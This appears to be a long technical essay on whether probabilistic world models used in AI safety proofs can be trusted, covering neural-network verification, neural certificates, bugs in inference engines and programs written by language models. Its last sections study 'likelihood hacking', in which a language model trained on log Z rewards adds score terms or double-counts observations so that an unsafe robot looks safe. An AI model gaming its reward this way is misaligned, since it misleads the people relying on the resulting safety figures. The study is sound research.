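In a typical deep generative model written in Pyro, the program draws a few dozen random numbers and a network turns them into the brightness of every pixel in an image. The code may be ten lines long, but nearly everything the model has learned is in the network's weights. On the 2024 proposal's scale, such a model seems closer to level 1, a black-box simulator, than to a model that experts can audit. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so retraining the network means redoing the proof.

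A network that only proposes traces is much less of a problem. Suppose an engine uses importance sampling on Program A after a warning, and a network proposes ice with probability q. Icy runs get a weight of 0.2 × 0.8/q, and dry runs get 0.8 × 0.1/(1 − q). With a perfect network, q is 2/3 and every run has the same weight, 0.24. If q is 0.01, the estimated collision probability still converges to 0.07, but 100 runs have a 37% chance of including no ice. If q is 0, no runs are icy and the estimate converges to 0.01 instead.

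Rounding alone can cause this last failure. Networks usually turn a score s into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In 32-bit arithmetic, a score of 18 for a dry road gives a probability of exactly 1, which leaves 0 for ice.

The engineer can prevent this by tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to draw from the network or from the prior. If the weights are computed for this mixture, the largest possible weight is at most twice what it was without the network. By the earlier formula for weighted runs, a statistical bound then requires about 970,000 runs instead of 243,000, and it holds however bad the network is. Variational inference has no such protection unless the engine reweights the guide's draws.

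### How intervals grow from layer to layer

Most exact solvers cannot handle a neural network inside the model. Dice has no real numbers, and SPPL cannot add two random variables, which every neuron does. Interval methods such as GuBPI can handle networks in principle, but they have difficulty splitting even 20 random numbers into boxes, and a colour photograph may consist of 150,528 numbers.

Using one large box instead makes the bounds too loose. Suppose each layer of a network has two neurons, and the layers alternate between these two calculations:

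$$u = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad v = \text{ReLU}(a-b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right), \quad b = \text{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{u-v}{2}\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others unchanged. If a starts between 9 and 11 and b between 4 and 6, nothing is ever negative, and every second layer restores the original a and b. Interval arithmetic gives a different result:

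| Layers | Interval for a | Interval for b | True ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 4 to 6 | 9 to 11 and 4 to 6 |
| 2 | 8 to 12 | 3 to 7 | the same |
| 4 | 6 to 14 | 1 to 9 | the same |

After one layer, u is between 13 and 17 and v is between 3 and 7. Interval arithmetic allows u = 17 and v = 3 together, although u = 17 requires a = 11 and v = 3 requires a = 9. If the robot accelerates whenever b exceeds 8, four layers are enough to make a safe network look unsafe. With starting values large enough that ReLU never changes them, twenty layers would make the intervals 1,024 times too wide.

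Specialised verifiers avoid much of this growth by bounding each neuron with linear formulas in the network's inputs. Here, u − v = 2b, so the formulas give the exact range of b. ReLU is not linear if a neuron's value could be positive or negative. The verifier can enclose the function between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or check the positive and negative cases separately. Checking them separately for 50 such neurons could mean 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

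### What neural-network verifiers can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition for these verifiers, in which 11 teams entered 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

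The largest network has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for this network, which allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. Three tools solved all 186 problems about small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of these problems originally took days to solve, and the time limit is now about two minutes each.

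Factors other than size also make networks hard to verify. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign networks with fewer than 2 million parameters each, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them.

Many of the properties are also modest. A typical one is that changing every pixel by up to some small amount never changes the classification. Ladner and colleagues report that a network trained to make such proofs easier classifies 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, but is provably correct on only 66.0% when each pixel can change by up to 2/255 of its range. With a limit of 8/255, which is still far less than the change fog or a dirty lens would cause, a similar network classifies 57.2% correctly and is provably correct on 35.5%.

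The competition doesn't require tools to produce proofs that others can check. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers may not notice unless another tool finds a counterexample. They recorded one wrong result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

A probabilistic program can incorporate a verifier's result in the same way as an unknown probability. Suppose a verifier proves that the ice network's output stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for a certain set of images. The robot that always crosses then has a collision probability between 0.0118 and 0.0172 in the model, which meets the cap of 0.02. This calculation requires no further analysis of the network. However, the verifier's proof shows only that the network outputs low probabilities of ice for these images, and the roads in them could still be icy.

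### Keeping the logic exact

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, separates the network from the reasoning. It extends ProbLog, a language of logical rules with probabilities attached, by letting networks supply some of those probabilities. In its standard example, a network reads two handwritten digits and a rule adds them. Suppose the network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 6. The sum is then 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

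DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a decision diagram, much as Dice does, so its answer is exact given the network's probabilities. The diagram also shows how each probability affects the answer, so the network can learn to recognize digits from examples labelled only with the digits' sum.

An auditor can read the rules, but the answer can still be wrong if the network's probabilities are wrong or the events they describe aren't independent. For example, if two cameras each have a 1% chance of missing a pedestrian, a rule that multiplies those chances gives a 0.01% chance that both miss. The true probability could be as high as 1% if both cameras fail in the same fog.

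### Certificates that are learned and then checked

When a network controls the robot, each action affects the network's next input, so bounding its output once is not enough. A supermartingale certificate, a function that never rises on average as the system runs, can provide a guarantee for the whole run. Finding such a function by hand is difficult for a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate, called a *neural certificate*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that these certificates need checking because, with approximation errors, training alone does not guarantee a valid certificate.

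Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, want to prove that a system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region, with probability at least ρ. Their starting point is a function V with three properties:

- V is at most 1 wherever the system can start.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region.
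- Until the system reaches its goal, V falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every step from any state where it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.99, V has to rise from 1 to 100 before anything unsafe happens. Since V falls on average, the probability that it rises this far is at most 1/100.

A learner trains V on sample states, and a checker divides the whole state space into cells. For each cell, the checker tests the third property at the centre, allowing for the most that V could change between the centre and the edge. If the property fails at the centre even without this allowance, the centre becomes a new training example. If it fails only with the allowance, the checker splits the cell.

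High probabilities make this harder. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to reach a million in the unsafe region. If that region is close to the start, V is very steep and the cells must be tiny. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also calculate tighter upper bounds on the network's steepness, because multiplying the bounds for each layer can greatly overstate it. In one small example, their method lowers the bound from 10 to 4.

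*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) deals with continuous-time systems. Its training objective includes the bounds for every cell, so the certificate is valid as soon as the objective reaches zero.

| Source | State variables | Certified probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | 2 (four systems) | 99.9999% | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Badings and colleagues | 3 (two systems) | 99.9999% and 99.99% | 7 to 8 minutes |
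| Badings and colleagues | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

The five-variable proof needed 342,000 cells, and the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A robot among several pedestrians has far more than five state variables.

For a system with ten variables, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at a million random states instead. This takes only a minute and a half and shows, with 99.9999999% confidence, that the conditions hold everywhere except in a region with at most 0.013% of the volume. The result is much weaker than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a box with 0.013% of the volume can be 41% as wide as the whole space in every direction. If the system regularly passes through that box, the certificate proves nothing about its safety, as they acknowledge.

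Neural certificates also work for probabilistic programs. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) trains them to bound probabilities and uses a solver of the same type as Z3 to ensure they are sound. Such solvers scale poorly to deep networks, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use α,β-CROWN as the checker instead. In the competition, three tools solved all 12 problems about safety certificates for control systems with two to six variables; six of the 12 certificates were invalid.

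### Language models as distributions

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), so a program can sample from it as it would sample a coin flip. Staton uses LLaMPPL, a language built on this idea, to continue the words "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. If the program blocks only the tokens that immediately break the rule, it can get stuck partway through a longer word, such as "mortgage".

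Conditioning on the rule also changes the probabilities of earlier choices. Suppose the model starts a text one way with probability 0.9 and another way with probability 0.1, and then obeys the rule 1% of the time after the first start and half the time after the second. Given that the text obeys the rule, the second start has probability 0.05/(0.009 + 0.05), or about 85%. Any text the program returns obeys the rule, but LLaMPPL uses sequential Monte Carlo, so these probabilities are correct only in the limit as the number of particles grows.

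*PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to programs that call language models and other tools several times. It defines a program's meaning as the limit of infinitely many weighted runs, but uses five runs in its main tests. In one example, the task is to write a short mathematical function. Three of the five runs produce the same wrong function, and the only run that produces the right function receives 99.988% of the weight.

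The weights come from a language model's judgement of the plan and from an automatic check for coding errors. Either can be misleading, so the resulting figure is not the probability that the function is correct. Weighting five runs raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics from 84% to 94%, but lowered another's accuracy on a programming test from 21% to 8%. Mandel and colleagues avoid calling such scores "verifiers" because the word wrongly implies that they are sound.

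The same method is much safer when something else checks the result. In another test, a language model wrote proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, which checked every proof, so the model's mistakes could waste time but not get a false theorem accepted. With the same token budget, sequential Monte Carlo with 40 parallel runs solved 95 of 244 problems, compared with about 73 for a single run that kept retrying.

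A world model might use a language model to predict how a pedestrian reacts to a robot. No current verifier could bound all the replies of a large language model, but simulation would still give a statistical bound on the collision probability. That bound would apply to simulated pedestrians who behave as the language model predicts.

### What is a pedestrian?

An engineer would like to prove that a vision network detects every pedestrian, but nobody has a mathematical definition of which images contain one. If such a definition existed, the engineer could use it in place of the network. Verifiers instead prove properties that can be defined, such as that small changes to an image don't change the output. Even a complete proof of this property doesn't show that the network detects pedestrians, because a network that never detects anyone also has the property for every image.

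*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, 2016) argues that the specification should apply to the whole system. For a car, the specification could require a minimum distance from other road users. A world model already contains everyone's position, so this requirement can be stated precisely without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Harmless errors, such as failing to detect someone far away whom the car will never approach, don't violate the requirement.

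Engineers can then use the specification to work out how accurate the network must be. Suppose someone is in the robot's path on one crossing in 1,000, and the specification allows one collision in 100,000 crossings. If every miss causes a collision, the network may miss at most 1% of these people. A test of 299 independent encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the network meets this limit. People still have to judge whether someone was in the path, but they don't have to write down a definition of what that means.

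I think this reply is right about where to put the specification, but a full proof also needs a model of what the camera records in each situation. Two of the competition's benchmarks use a neural image generator for this. In one, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the resulting image. The tools try to prove that the estimate stays close to the original distance. The best tools proved this for 8 of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unsolved. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but a real camera may record images outside that set.

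## Can the software that runs the program be trusted?

Even if the world model is accurate and the inference method is sound, a software bug can make the safety proof fail. Such bugs are hard to detect when the output is random. One wrongly sorted list is enough to show that a sorting program is faulty. But a correct inference engine running Program A after a warning returns "collision" 7% of the time, and a faulty one might return it 6% of the time. Both engines give the same two possible answers, so no single run can reveal the bug. Telling them apart takes about 6,600 runs, with a 5% chance of error either way. This test also requires knowing the right answer, which a table provides for Program A, but people mostly use inference engines when nobody knows the right answer.

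### What testers have found

Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues published the most detailed count of these bugs in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (2018). They searched the public code histories of Stan, Pyro and Edward, a language similar to Pyro, and found fixes for 118 bugs specific to probabilistic inference. They then built a testing tool, ProbFuzz, which found 67 more.

| Kind of bug | Usual symptom | Past bugs | New bugs |
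|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or formula | A plausible but inaccurate answer | 35 | 5 |
| Wrong dimensions or boundary values | A crash or an invalid number | 38 | 54 |
| General numerical errors | An inaccurate answer or an invalid number | 19 | 3 |
| Errors in using the host language | A failed build, a crash or a wrong answer | 26 | 5 |

One past bug made Pyro count certain values twice. If an engine counted Program A's warning twice, it would calculate the probability of ice as 94% instead of 67%, without crashing.

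ProbFuzz starts from a template, such as a regression with blanks for its distributions, and fills in the blanks at random. It then translates the result into each language, adds suitable data and compares the answers. It found 45 new bugs in Pyro, 16 in Edward and 6 in Stan. By publication, developers had accepted fixes for 51 of these bugs and rejected 8 reports. Thirty of the accepted fixes were to PyTorch, the library underneath Pyro, so Pyro's answers also depend on PyTorch being correct.

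Wrong algorithms and formulas made up 30% of the past bugs but only 7% of the new ones. The difference probably reflects how the new bugs were found rather than a real decline. An automated tool easily recognizes a crash, but a person has to investigate each suspicious answer by hand.

In one generated program, every y value was exactly seven times its x value, so the estimated slope should have been 7. Pyro, Edward and an older system called BUGS all gave about 7, but Stan gave about 1. One of the program's parameters had to lie between 0 and 1, but its declaration omitted those limits, so Stan tried values outside them, where the density is undefined. Adding the limits fixed the answer. Stan had printed warnings, but according to its manual, a program can often continue despite them. It is debatable whether the bug was in Stan or in the program, but an engineer who ignored the warnings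 would have had the wrong slope.

Later studies have mostly improved the methods of testing. *Storm* (Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shrinks failing programs to make them easier to debug. On programs that made Stan fail, it removed about half the code and 96% of the iterations. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an AI agent that works out what properties a piece of code should have and searches for violations. It found bugs in NumPy and SciPy, on which much probabilistic software in Python depends. But since 2025 nobody seems to have published a count of bugs in inference engines that could be compared with ProbFuzz's, so it is unclear how much more reliable today's versions are.

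### Deciding whether a random answer is wrong

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test has passed. For Program A, a test could draw 10,000 samples, and the oracle could pass the engine if between 600 and 800 of them are collisions. A correct engine would then fail only about once in 10,000 tests. An engine with a collision probability of 9% would almost always fail, but one with 7.5% would pass 97% of the time. Narrower limits would catch more bugs but would fail a correct engine more often, unless the test draws more samples.

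When the right answer is unknown, ProbFuzz looks for disagreement between systems. For small programs, it can also compare them with PSI's exact answer. If two systems give averages x and y, it calculates

$$\frac{|x-y|}{|x|+|y|}$$

and flags the program if the result exceeds a chosen threshold, which was 0.1 in the experiments. For Stan's slope of 1 and the correct slope of 7, the result is 0.75. But an engine that reported a collision probability of 0.0195 when the true value was 0.0235 would score only 0.09. It would pass, even though the true risk is above the cap of 0.02 and the reported risk is below it. Comparing systems also cannot reveal a bug that they all share.

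Programmers usually test a random program by running it an arbitrary number of times. *ProbTest* (2025) replaces this with a method that has statistical guarantees. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (Jarma, Dall and colleagues, 2026) turns advice from a popular statistics textbook into 17 automatic checks. One check generates artificial data from known parameter values and tests whether the model can recover those values. These checks are meant to find mistakes in models rather than engines, but random results complicate both kinds of testing.

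Jarma and colleagues applied the checks to 59 models written in PyMC, a widely used Python-based language, in 123 tests. They ran each test 200 times, and only six sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Two hundred runs would almost certainly reveal a test whose result changes 3.5% of the time, but would probably miss one whose result changes 0.1% of the time.

They also tried mutation testing, a standard way to measure how good a set of tests is. It makes small random changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and counts how many the tests catch. Most of the 3,797 altered models crashed. Among those that ran and passed, none had a significantly different distribution. Mutation testing therefore produces very few of the quiet errors that matter most here, so a good score would be little evidence that the tests can catch them.

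### When the model and the guide disagree

Some errors come from combining two programs that are each fine alone. Variational inference in Pyro uses two programs, a model and a guide. *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports a mismatch between them in an official Pyro example that fits a line to data. The model draws the size of the noise, `sigma`, uniformly between 0 and 10, but the guide draws it from a bell curve, which gives some probability to all real numbers, including negative ones.

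The engine is supposed to minimise the KL divergence, which depends on the ratio of the guide's density to the model's. For a negative `sigma`, the model's density is 0, so the calculation divides by 0 and the divergence is undefined. The program can still run and print a result, because the guide starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 and would essentially never draw a negative number at that point.

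Matching the two ranges isn't enough to fix this example. If the guide also draws `sigma` uniformly between 0 and 10, it sometimes produces values very close to 0. Such values imply almost no noise in the data, so the logarithm of the data's density falls like −1/`sigma`². The average of 1/`sigma`² over this range is infinite, so the divergence is infinite too. A guide that keeps `sigma` above some positive minimum would avoid this.

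The algorithm can fail even when the objective is well defined. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the guide is uniform between θ − 1 and θ + 1, and the best θ is 1. The score estimator, a standard algorithm, uses the slope of the guide's log density to determine which way to move θ. This density is ½ wherever the guide can draw a value, so the slope is always 0, and if θ starts at 3, it stays there.

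Lee and colleagues wrote an analyser that checks whether a Pyro model and guide allow compatible values. On eight examples from Pyro's website, it found the `sigma` bug and one unusual use of the engine, and proved that the model and guide were compatible in the other six.

A programming language can also rule out such mismatches before anything runs by enforcing absolute continuity. One distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to another if every event with positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second. Importance sampling requires the posterior to be absolutely continuous with respect to the guide, because otherwise the engine can never draw some of the possible traces. Variational inference requires the guide to be absolutely continuous with respect to the posterior.

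In 2020, Alexander Lew and colleagues introduced trace types, which describe the random choices a program can make and the values each can take. If the model's and guide's types are compatible, the guarantee holds for several inference algorithms. But the system doesn't handle general `if` statements that change which random choices the program makes.

*Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) covers both such statements and recursion. The model and guide run side by side. The guide sends the model each value it draws, and the model sends back the branch it takes. A guide type describes the permitted sequence of these messages. For one model in the paper, the type is roughly "a positive number, then either nothing or a number between 0 and 1". If both programs follow the same type, they have the same set of possible traces, so absolute continuity holds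 in both directions. The software infers the types within milliseconds and translates the programs into Pyro.

These types would reject the guide with negative values of `sigma`, but not the one with values too close to 0, so their guarantee for variational inference is only partial. They also don't ensure that a guide is accurate. The guide that missed worn brakes would pass because it gave every braking distance some probability. Rounding can also undermine the guarantee, for example when an ice network's probability rounds to exactly 0.

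### Engines that come with proofs

In 2023, Joseph Tassarotti and Jean-Baptiste Tristan published ProbCompCert, a compiler for a subset of Stan. They proved in Rocq that its main steps preserve the distribution the program defines. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* traces the compiler to SlicStan, an earlier formal semantics for Stan.

One step in Stan's compiler shows why this is worth proving. Stan's sampler needs variables that can take any real value, so the compiler replaces a parameter r between 0 and 1, such as an unknown frequency of ice, with u = log(r/(1 − r)). It then has to multiply the density by r(1 − r), because equal steps in u do not correspond to equal steps in r. If it left out this factor, the prior beta(2, 8) in the Stan version of Program A would become beta(1, 7). The average frequency of ice would fall from 0.2 to 0.125, and the probability of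 ice after a warning would fall from 67% to 53%.

The theorem covers this translation but not the sampler that uses the result. It also treats floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers normally use, as if they were exact. An engineer could therefore trust that the compiled density is correct, apart from rounding, but wouldn't know whether the sampler had found all of the density's peaks.

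Zar, by Alexander Bagnall, Gordon Stewart and Anindya Banerjee (2023), verifies the sampler itself for discrete programs with loops and observations. It builds every random choice from fair coin flips. To return true with probability 1/5, for example, a program can flip three coins to get a number from 0 to 7, return true for 0 and false for 1 to 4, and start again for 5, 6 or 7. The main theorem is that, if the coin flips are fair, the fraction of samples in any event converges to that event's probability under the wp rules. Each sample is also an exact draw, so Hoeffding's inequality can give a statistical bound on the error of an estimate from finitely many samples. Zar restarts the run whenever an observation fails, so it is still slow when the observed data are unlikely.

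Zar avoids floating-point numbers in its sampling, which removes a source of error. Many libraries generate 32-bit random numbers between 0 and 1 as multiples of 2⁻²⁴. Suppose a crash should have probability one in a billion. The test `random() < 1e-9` succeeds only when the random number is exactly 0, which happens 60 times too often. The test `random() > 1 - 1e-9` should be equivalent, but 1 − 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1, so the crash never happens. For continuous distributions, rounding is harder to avoid. One approach is to compare the software with an ideal version that uses real numbers, as Ilya Mironov did for a privacy mechanism that Sato mentions.

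Users of Zar still have to trust the source of random bits, Rocq's proof checker, and the tools that turn the verified code into a running program. Even a correct sampler can give wrong results if its source of random bits is poor. For example, a simulator that starts each run from a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different runs, so a crash with probability one in 100 billion would probably not occur in any of them.

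Other researchers have proved inference algorithms correct one part at a time. In 2018, Adam Ścibior and colleagues split sequential Monte Carlo and Markov chain methods into steps that each preserve the program's meaning, so any valid combination of them does too. One such step is resampling. Suppose an icy run has weight 0.8 and a dry run has weight 0.1. Resampling replaces them with two runs of weight 0.45, each icy with probability 8/9. The total weight of the icy runs is then 2 × 0.45 × 8/9 = 0.8 on average, the same as before.

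In 2021, Daniel Lundén, Johannes Borgström and David Broman proved that, under mild conditions, the resampling steps can go anywhere in a program without changing the result that inference converges to. *Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* takes a similar approach to variational inference and proves that the automatically derived estimates of the objective's slope are correct on average. All these results concern idealised algorithms, so they don't rule out bugs in the actual code, such as the undocumented assumption behind Pyro's failure on the lost pedestrian. They also don't bound the error of a finite run.

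### What verification costs now

Until recently, proving a whole engine correct would have been an enormous project. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years to verify, according to Anthropic's October 2026 report on AI-written proofs. The AI proof-writing project covered 123 libraries and uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The total in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) averages about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. No human could review that much, so the result depends on software that checks the proofs.

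This is strong evidence that the labour of writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle. However, the properties in Anthropic's project were much simpler than the correctness of an inference engine. One was that a test program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such a proof would not have caught Pyro's double counting, since the code could have counted a value twice without any memory error. To rule that out, someone has to state which distribution the engine should produce, which requires a formal semantics for the language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that because proofs now take less work, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. This seems especially true for inference engines.

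### Checking each answer instead of the engine

An engine doesn't need to be trustworthy if each answer comes with a certificate that a small, trusted program can check. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) makes the same argument for AI-written proofs.

Recall the patrol robot that crashes each second with probability one in 10 million and finishes with the same probability. An unsound stopping rule made a model checker report a crash probability of 0.083 instead of 1/2. If the checker had to certify 0.083 as an upper bound h, it would need to satisfy

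$$10^{-7} + (1 - 2\times 10^{-7})\,h \;\le\; h.$$

This is true only if h is at least 1/2, so the certificate would fail. Larger models need one such inequality for each state, and checking them all takes a single pass. In 2025, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Tim Quatmann and colleagues extended the model checker Storm to produce such certificates, and verified a certificate checker in Isabelle.

| Method | Possible certificate | Work for the checker |
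|---|---|---|
| Finite-state model checking | A bound for every state | One inequality per state |
| Loop proofs | An invariant | An inequality that covers every state of the loop |
| Decision diagrams | The diagram, and a proof that it matches the program | Check the proof, then add up the probabilities |
| Boxes of traces | The list of boxes | Recompute every box with safe rounding |
| Independent simulation | The random seed and the program | Repeat all the runs |
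| Markov chains and variational inference | None for the error in general | Can confirm only that the engine followed its steps |

For decision diagrams, the hard part is proving that the diagram represents the right formula. In 2023, Randal Bryant and colleagues showed how to generate such proofs for a related kind of diagram and check them with a checker verified in Lean. Extending this to Dice looks feasible, but the translation from program to formula would need its own proof.

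Checking GuBPI's boxes would take nearly as long as computing them, but the checker could be much simpler because it wouldn't need code for choosing how to divide up the traces. Diabolo already does this in part, using exact fractions to check candidate invariants from a numerical solver. Zaiser and colleagues also recommend using guaranteed bounds to check samplers, though an answer inside the bounds may still be wrong.

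A certificate for simulation also needs a seed from a source that the engine can't influence, like the public randomness in the British programme's plan for certified inference runs. The verifier has to fix the program and the number of runs before the seed is known.

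## Can an AI be trusted to write the program?

Even with a trustworthy inference engine, somebody has to write the program it runs. Engineers have written world models by hand for well-understood settings such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models can be accurate enough for an AI system that deals with human users, ecosystems or the world economy, so they suggest having language models write much of the code. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. Rewarding an AI system for accuracy may teach it to write programs that only appear accurate.

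### From sentences to programs

In 2023, Lionel Wong and colleagues used a language model to translate English into Church. This approach would let an engineer describe Program A in ordinary sentences. "The road is icy about one day in five" becomes a definition, "the sensor has just given a warning" becomes a condition, and "will the robot crash?" becomes a query. Church's inference engine then computes the answer, so a reader can check the translation separately from the reasoning.

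In 2025, Wong and colleagues extended this to situations nobody has modelled in advance. The language model writes a small program for each situation, containing only the variables that seem relevant. On stories about sports contests, the programs' answers were closer to people's judgements than the language model's own answers were. This is evidence that the programs capture how people reason, but people's judgements can be wrong, and a safety proof needs a program that matches the world.

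### Learning rules from observation

PoE-World (Piriyakulkij and colleagues, 2025) infers the rules of Atari games from observed play. A language model writes many small programs, and the system combines their predictions. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a related system for a survival game with many random events. OneLife learns from a single playthrough, with no goals or rewards specific to the game.

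An agent first explores the game. For each change it observes, a language model writes a law that consists of a condition and an effect. One law applies when the player tries to make a stone pickaxe and has wood and stone. Its effect is to remove one unit of each and add a pickaxe. OneLife then gives each law i a weight θᵢ, chosen to fit the observations, and combines the laws' probabilities φᵢ for each possible value v:

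$$p(v) \propto \prod_i \varphi_i(v)^{\theta_i}.$$

Suppose one law gives a skeleton a 90% chance of standing still and a 5% chance of stepping each way, while another gives each option a one-third chance. If the first law has weight 1, the skeleton stands still with probability 90%. Lowering that weight to 0.5 reduces the probability to 68%, and a weight of 0 removes the law.

Khan and colleagues tested the model by mixing the true next state of the game with 6 to 10 impossible ones. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% for PoE-World's method of weighting the same laws and 8.5% for random guessing. It also picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests. In one test, which compared making a sword before fighting zombies with fighting immediately, OneLife predicted rewards of 2.03 and 1.67, while the true rewards were 2.0 and 1.0. The correct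 ranking may be enough for planning, but a verifier has to compare the predicted number with a cap, so an error like the 67% overestimate of the second reward could lead to a wrong result.

*CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to simulated businesses. Code written by a language model handles predictable effects, such as paying for an oven. For random quantities, such as the number of customers, the language model proposes a graph of which variables affect which. A search then adjusts the graph to fit the data while keeping it plausible to the language model, and neural networks learn the size of each effect.

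In a simulated coffee shop, they compared this graph with three alternatives:

| Model of the random variables | Error in predicted customers | Average money after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| CASSANDRA's graph | 32.6 | 9,951 |
| No links between the variables | 37.0 | 4,853 |
| Graph found without the language model's help | 31.3 | 1,670 |
| Variables linked in a random order | 30.3 | 988 |

The randomly ordered model predicted customer numbers best but earned only a tenth as much as CASSANDRA. A model can predict well from correlations that no longer hold once the planner starts changing prices and stock. Even CASSANDRA's graph contains a false link between the stocks of coffee and milk. In a harder theme-park simulation, an estimated 95% of businesses run with CASSANDRA survived 50 days, compared with 29% when the model treated the random variables as independent. These results came from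 GPT-4.1-mini, so current models would probably do better.

### Repairing programs with diagnostics

*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) uses automatic checks to get usable programs from small language models. As the model writes each statement, RefineStat checks that the distributions exist, variables are defined before use, and parameters have permitted names and values. If a statement fails a check, the language model rewrites it.

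RefineStat then runs the finished program and applies seven diagnostics, including R-hat, effective sample size and Pareto k-hat. If too many fail, the language model rewrites the prior or the part that describes how the data arise. RefineStat considers only the programs that pass at least five diagnostics and picks the one with the best estimated accuracy on data points left out of the fit. It performed about as well with language models of up to 8 billion parameters as an earlier method did with two copies of GPT-4.

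The five-out-of-seven rule is too lenient for a safety proof, because a program can fail R-hat and still count as reliable. Some mistakes also pass the checks on individual statements. Kanda and colleagues note that small models sometimes enter a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation. If a braking distance has a standard deviation of 2 metres, the program would use its variance, 4, instead. Since 4 is also a valid standard deviation, only a comparison with data or a careful reader could reveal the error.

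### Likelihood hacking

A natural way to train an AI system to write better models is to reward it when its programs give the observed data a high probability. The usual score is the logarithm of Z, the normalising constant. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* shows that a program can raise this score without making better predictions.

Let Z(y) be the normalising constant when the data are y. In a proper model, Z(y) is the probability or density of y, so its total over all possible data is 1. A program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for some setting of its inputs,

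$$\int Z(y)\,dy \neq 1,$$

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. Program A is fine, because Z is 0.24 for a warning and 0.76 for no warning.

If the program observes the same warning twice, Z becomes 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.136 for a warning and 0.656 for no warning. The total is 0.792, so the program counts as likelihood hacking, although its score has fallen. For precise measurements, double counting can raise the score instead. If a distance sensor's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the density of a perfectly predicted reading is about 4. Observing the reading twice gives a weight of about 16, and the total over all readings is about 2.8.

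Adding an arbitrary bonus to the score is even easier. Suppose an AI system adds a line to Program A that multiplies the weight of every dry-road run by 100. After a warning, Z rises from 0.24 to 8.16, so the score rises from −1.4 to 2.1. The posterior collision probability falls from 0.07 to 0.012, which is below the cap of 0.02. The robot now looks safe, although nothing about the road has changed. Multiplying the weight of every run by 100 would leave the posterior unchanged, but it would also raise the score, so a bad model could beat a good one.

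### How quickly did the exploits appear?

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to write PyMC programs that explain three coin flips. At each training step, they requested 800 programs and rewarded each valid one with its estimated log Z. The instructions listed `pm.Potential`, PyMC's command for adding score terms, as a permitted tool. Because there are only eight possible sets of flips, the researchers could add up Z over all of them and check whether the total was 1.

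By step 5 in both training runs, these checks had found programs that failed to normalise, one of the eight checked each time. One high-scoring exploit appeared in the first batch, presumably before training had any effect. The two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, and 4.6% and 3.6% of their valid programs used `pm.Potential`. A rough automatic check of seven untrained models flagged only 0.8% of their programs for any exploit.

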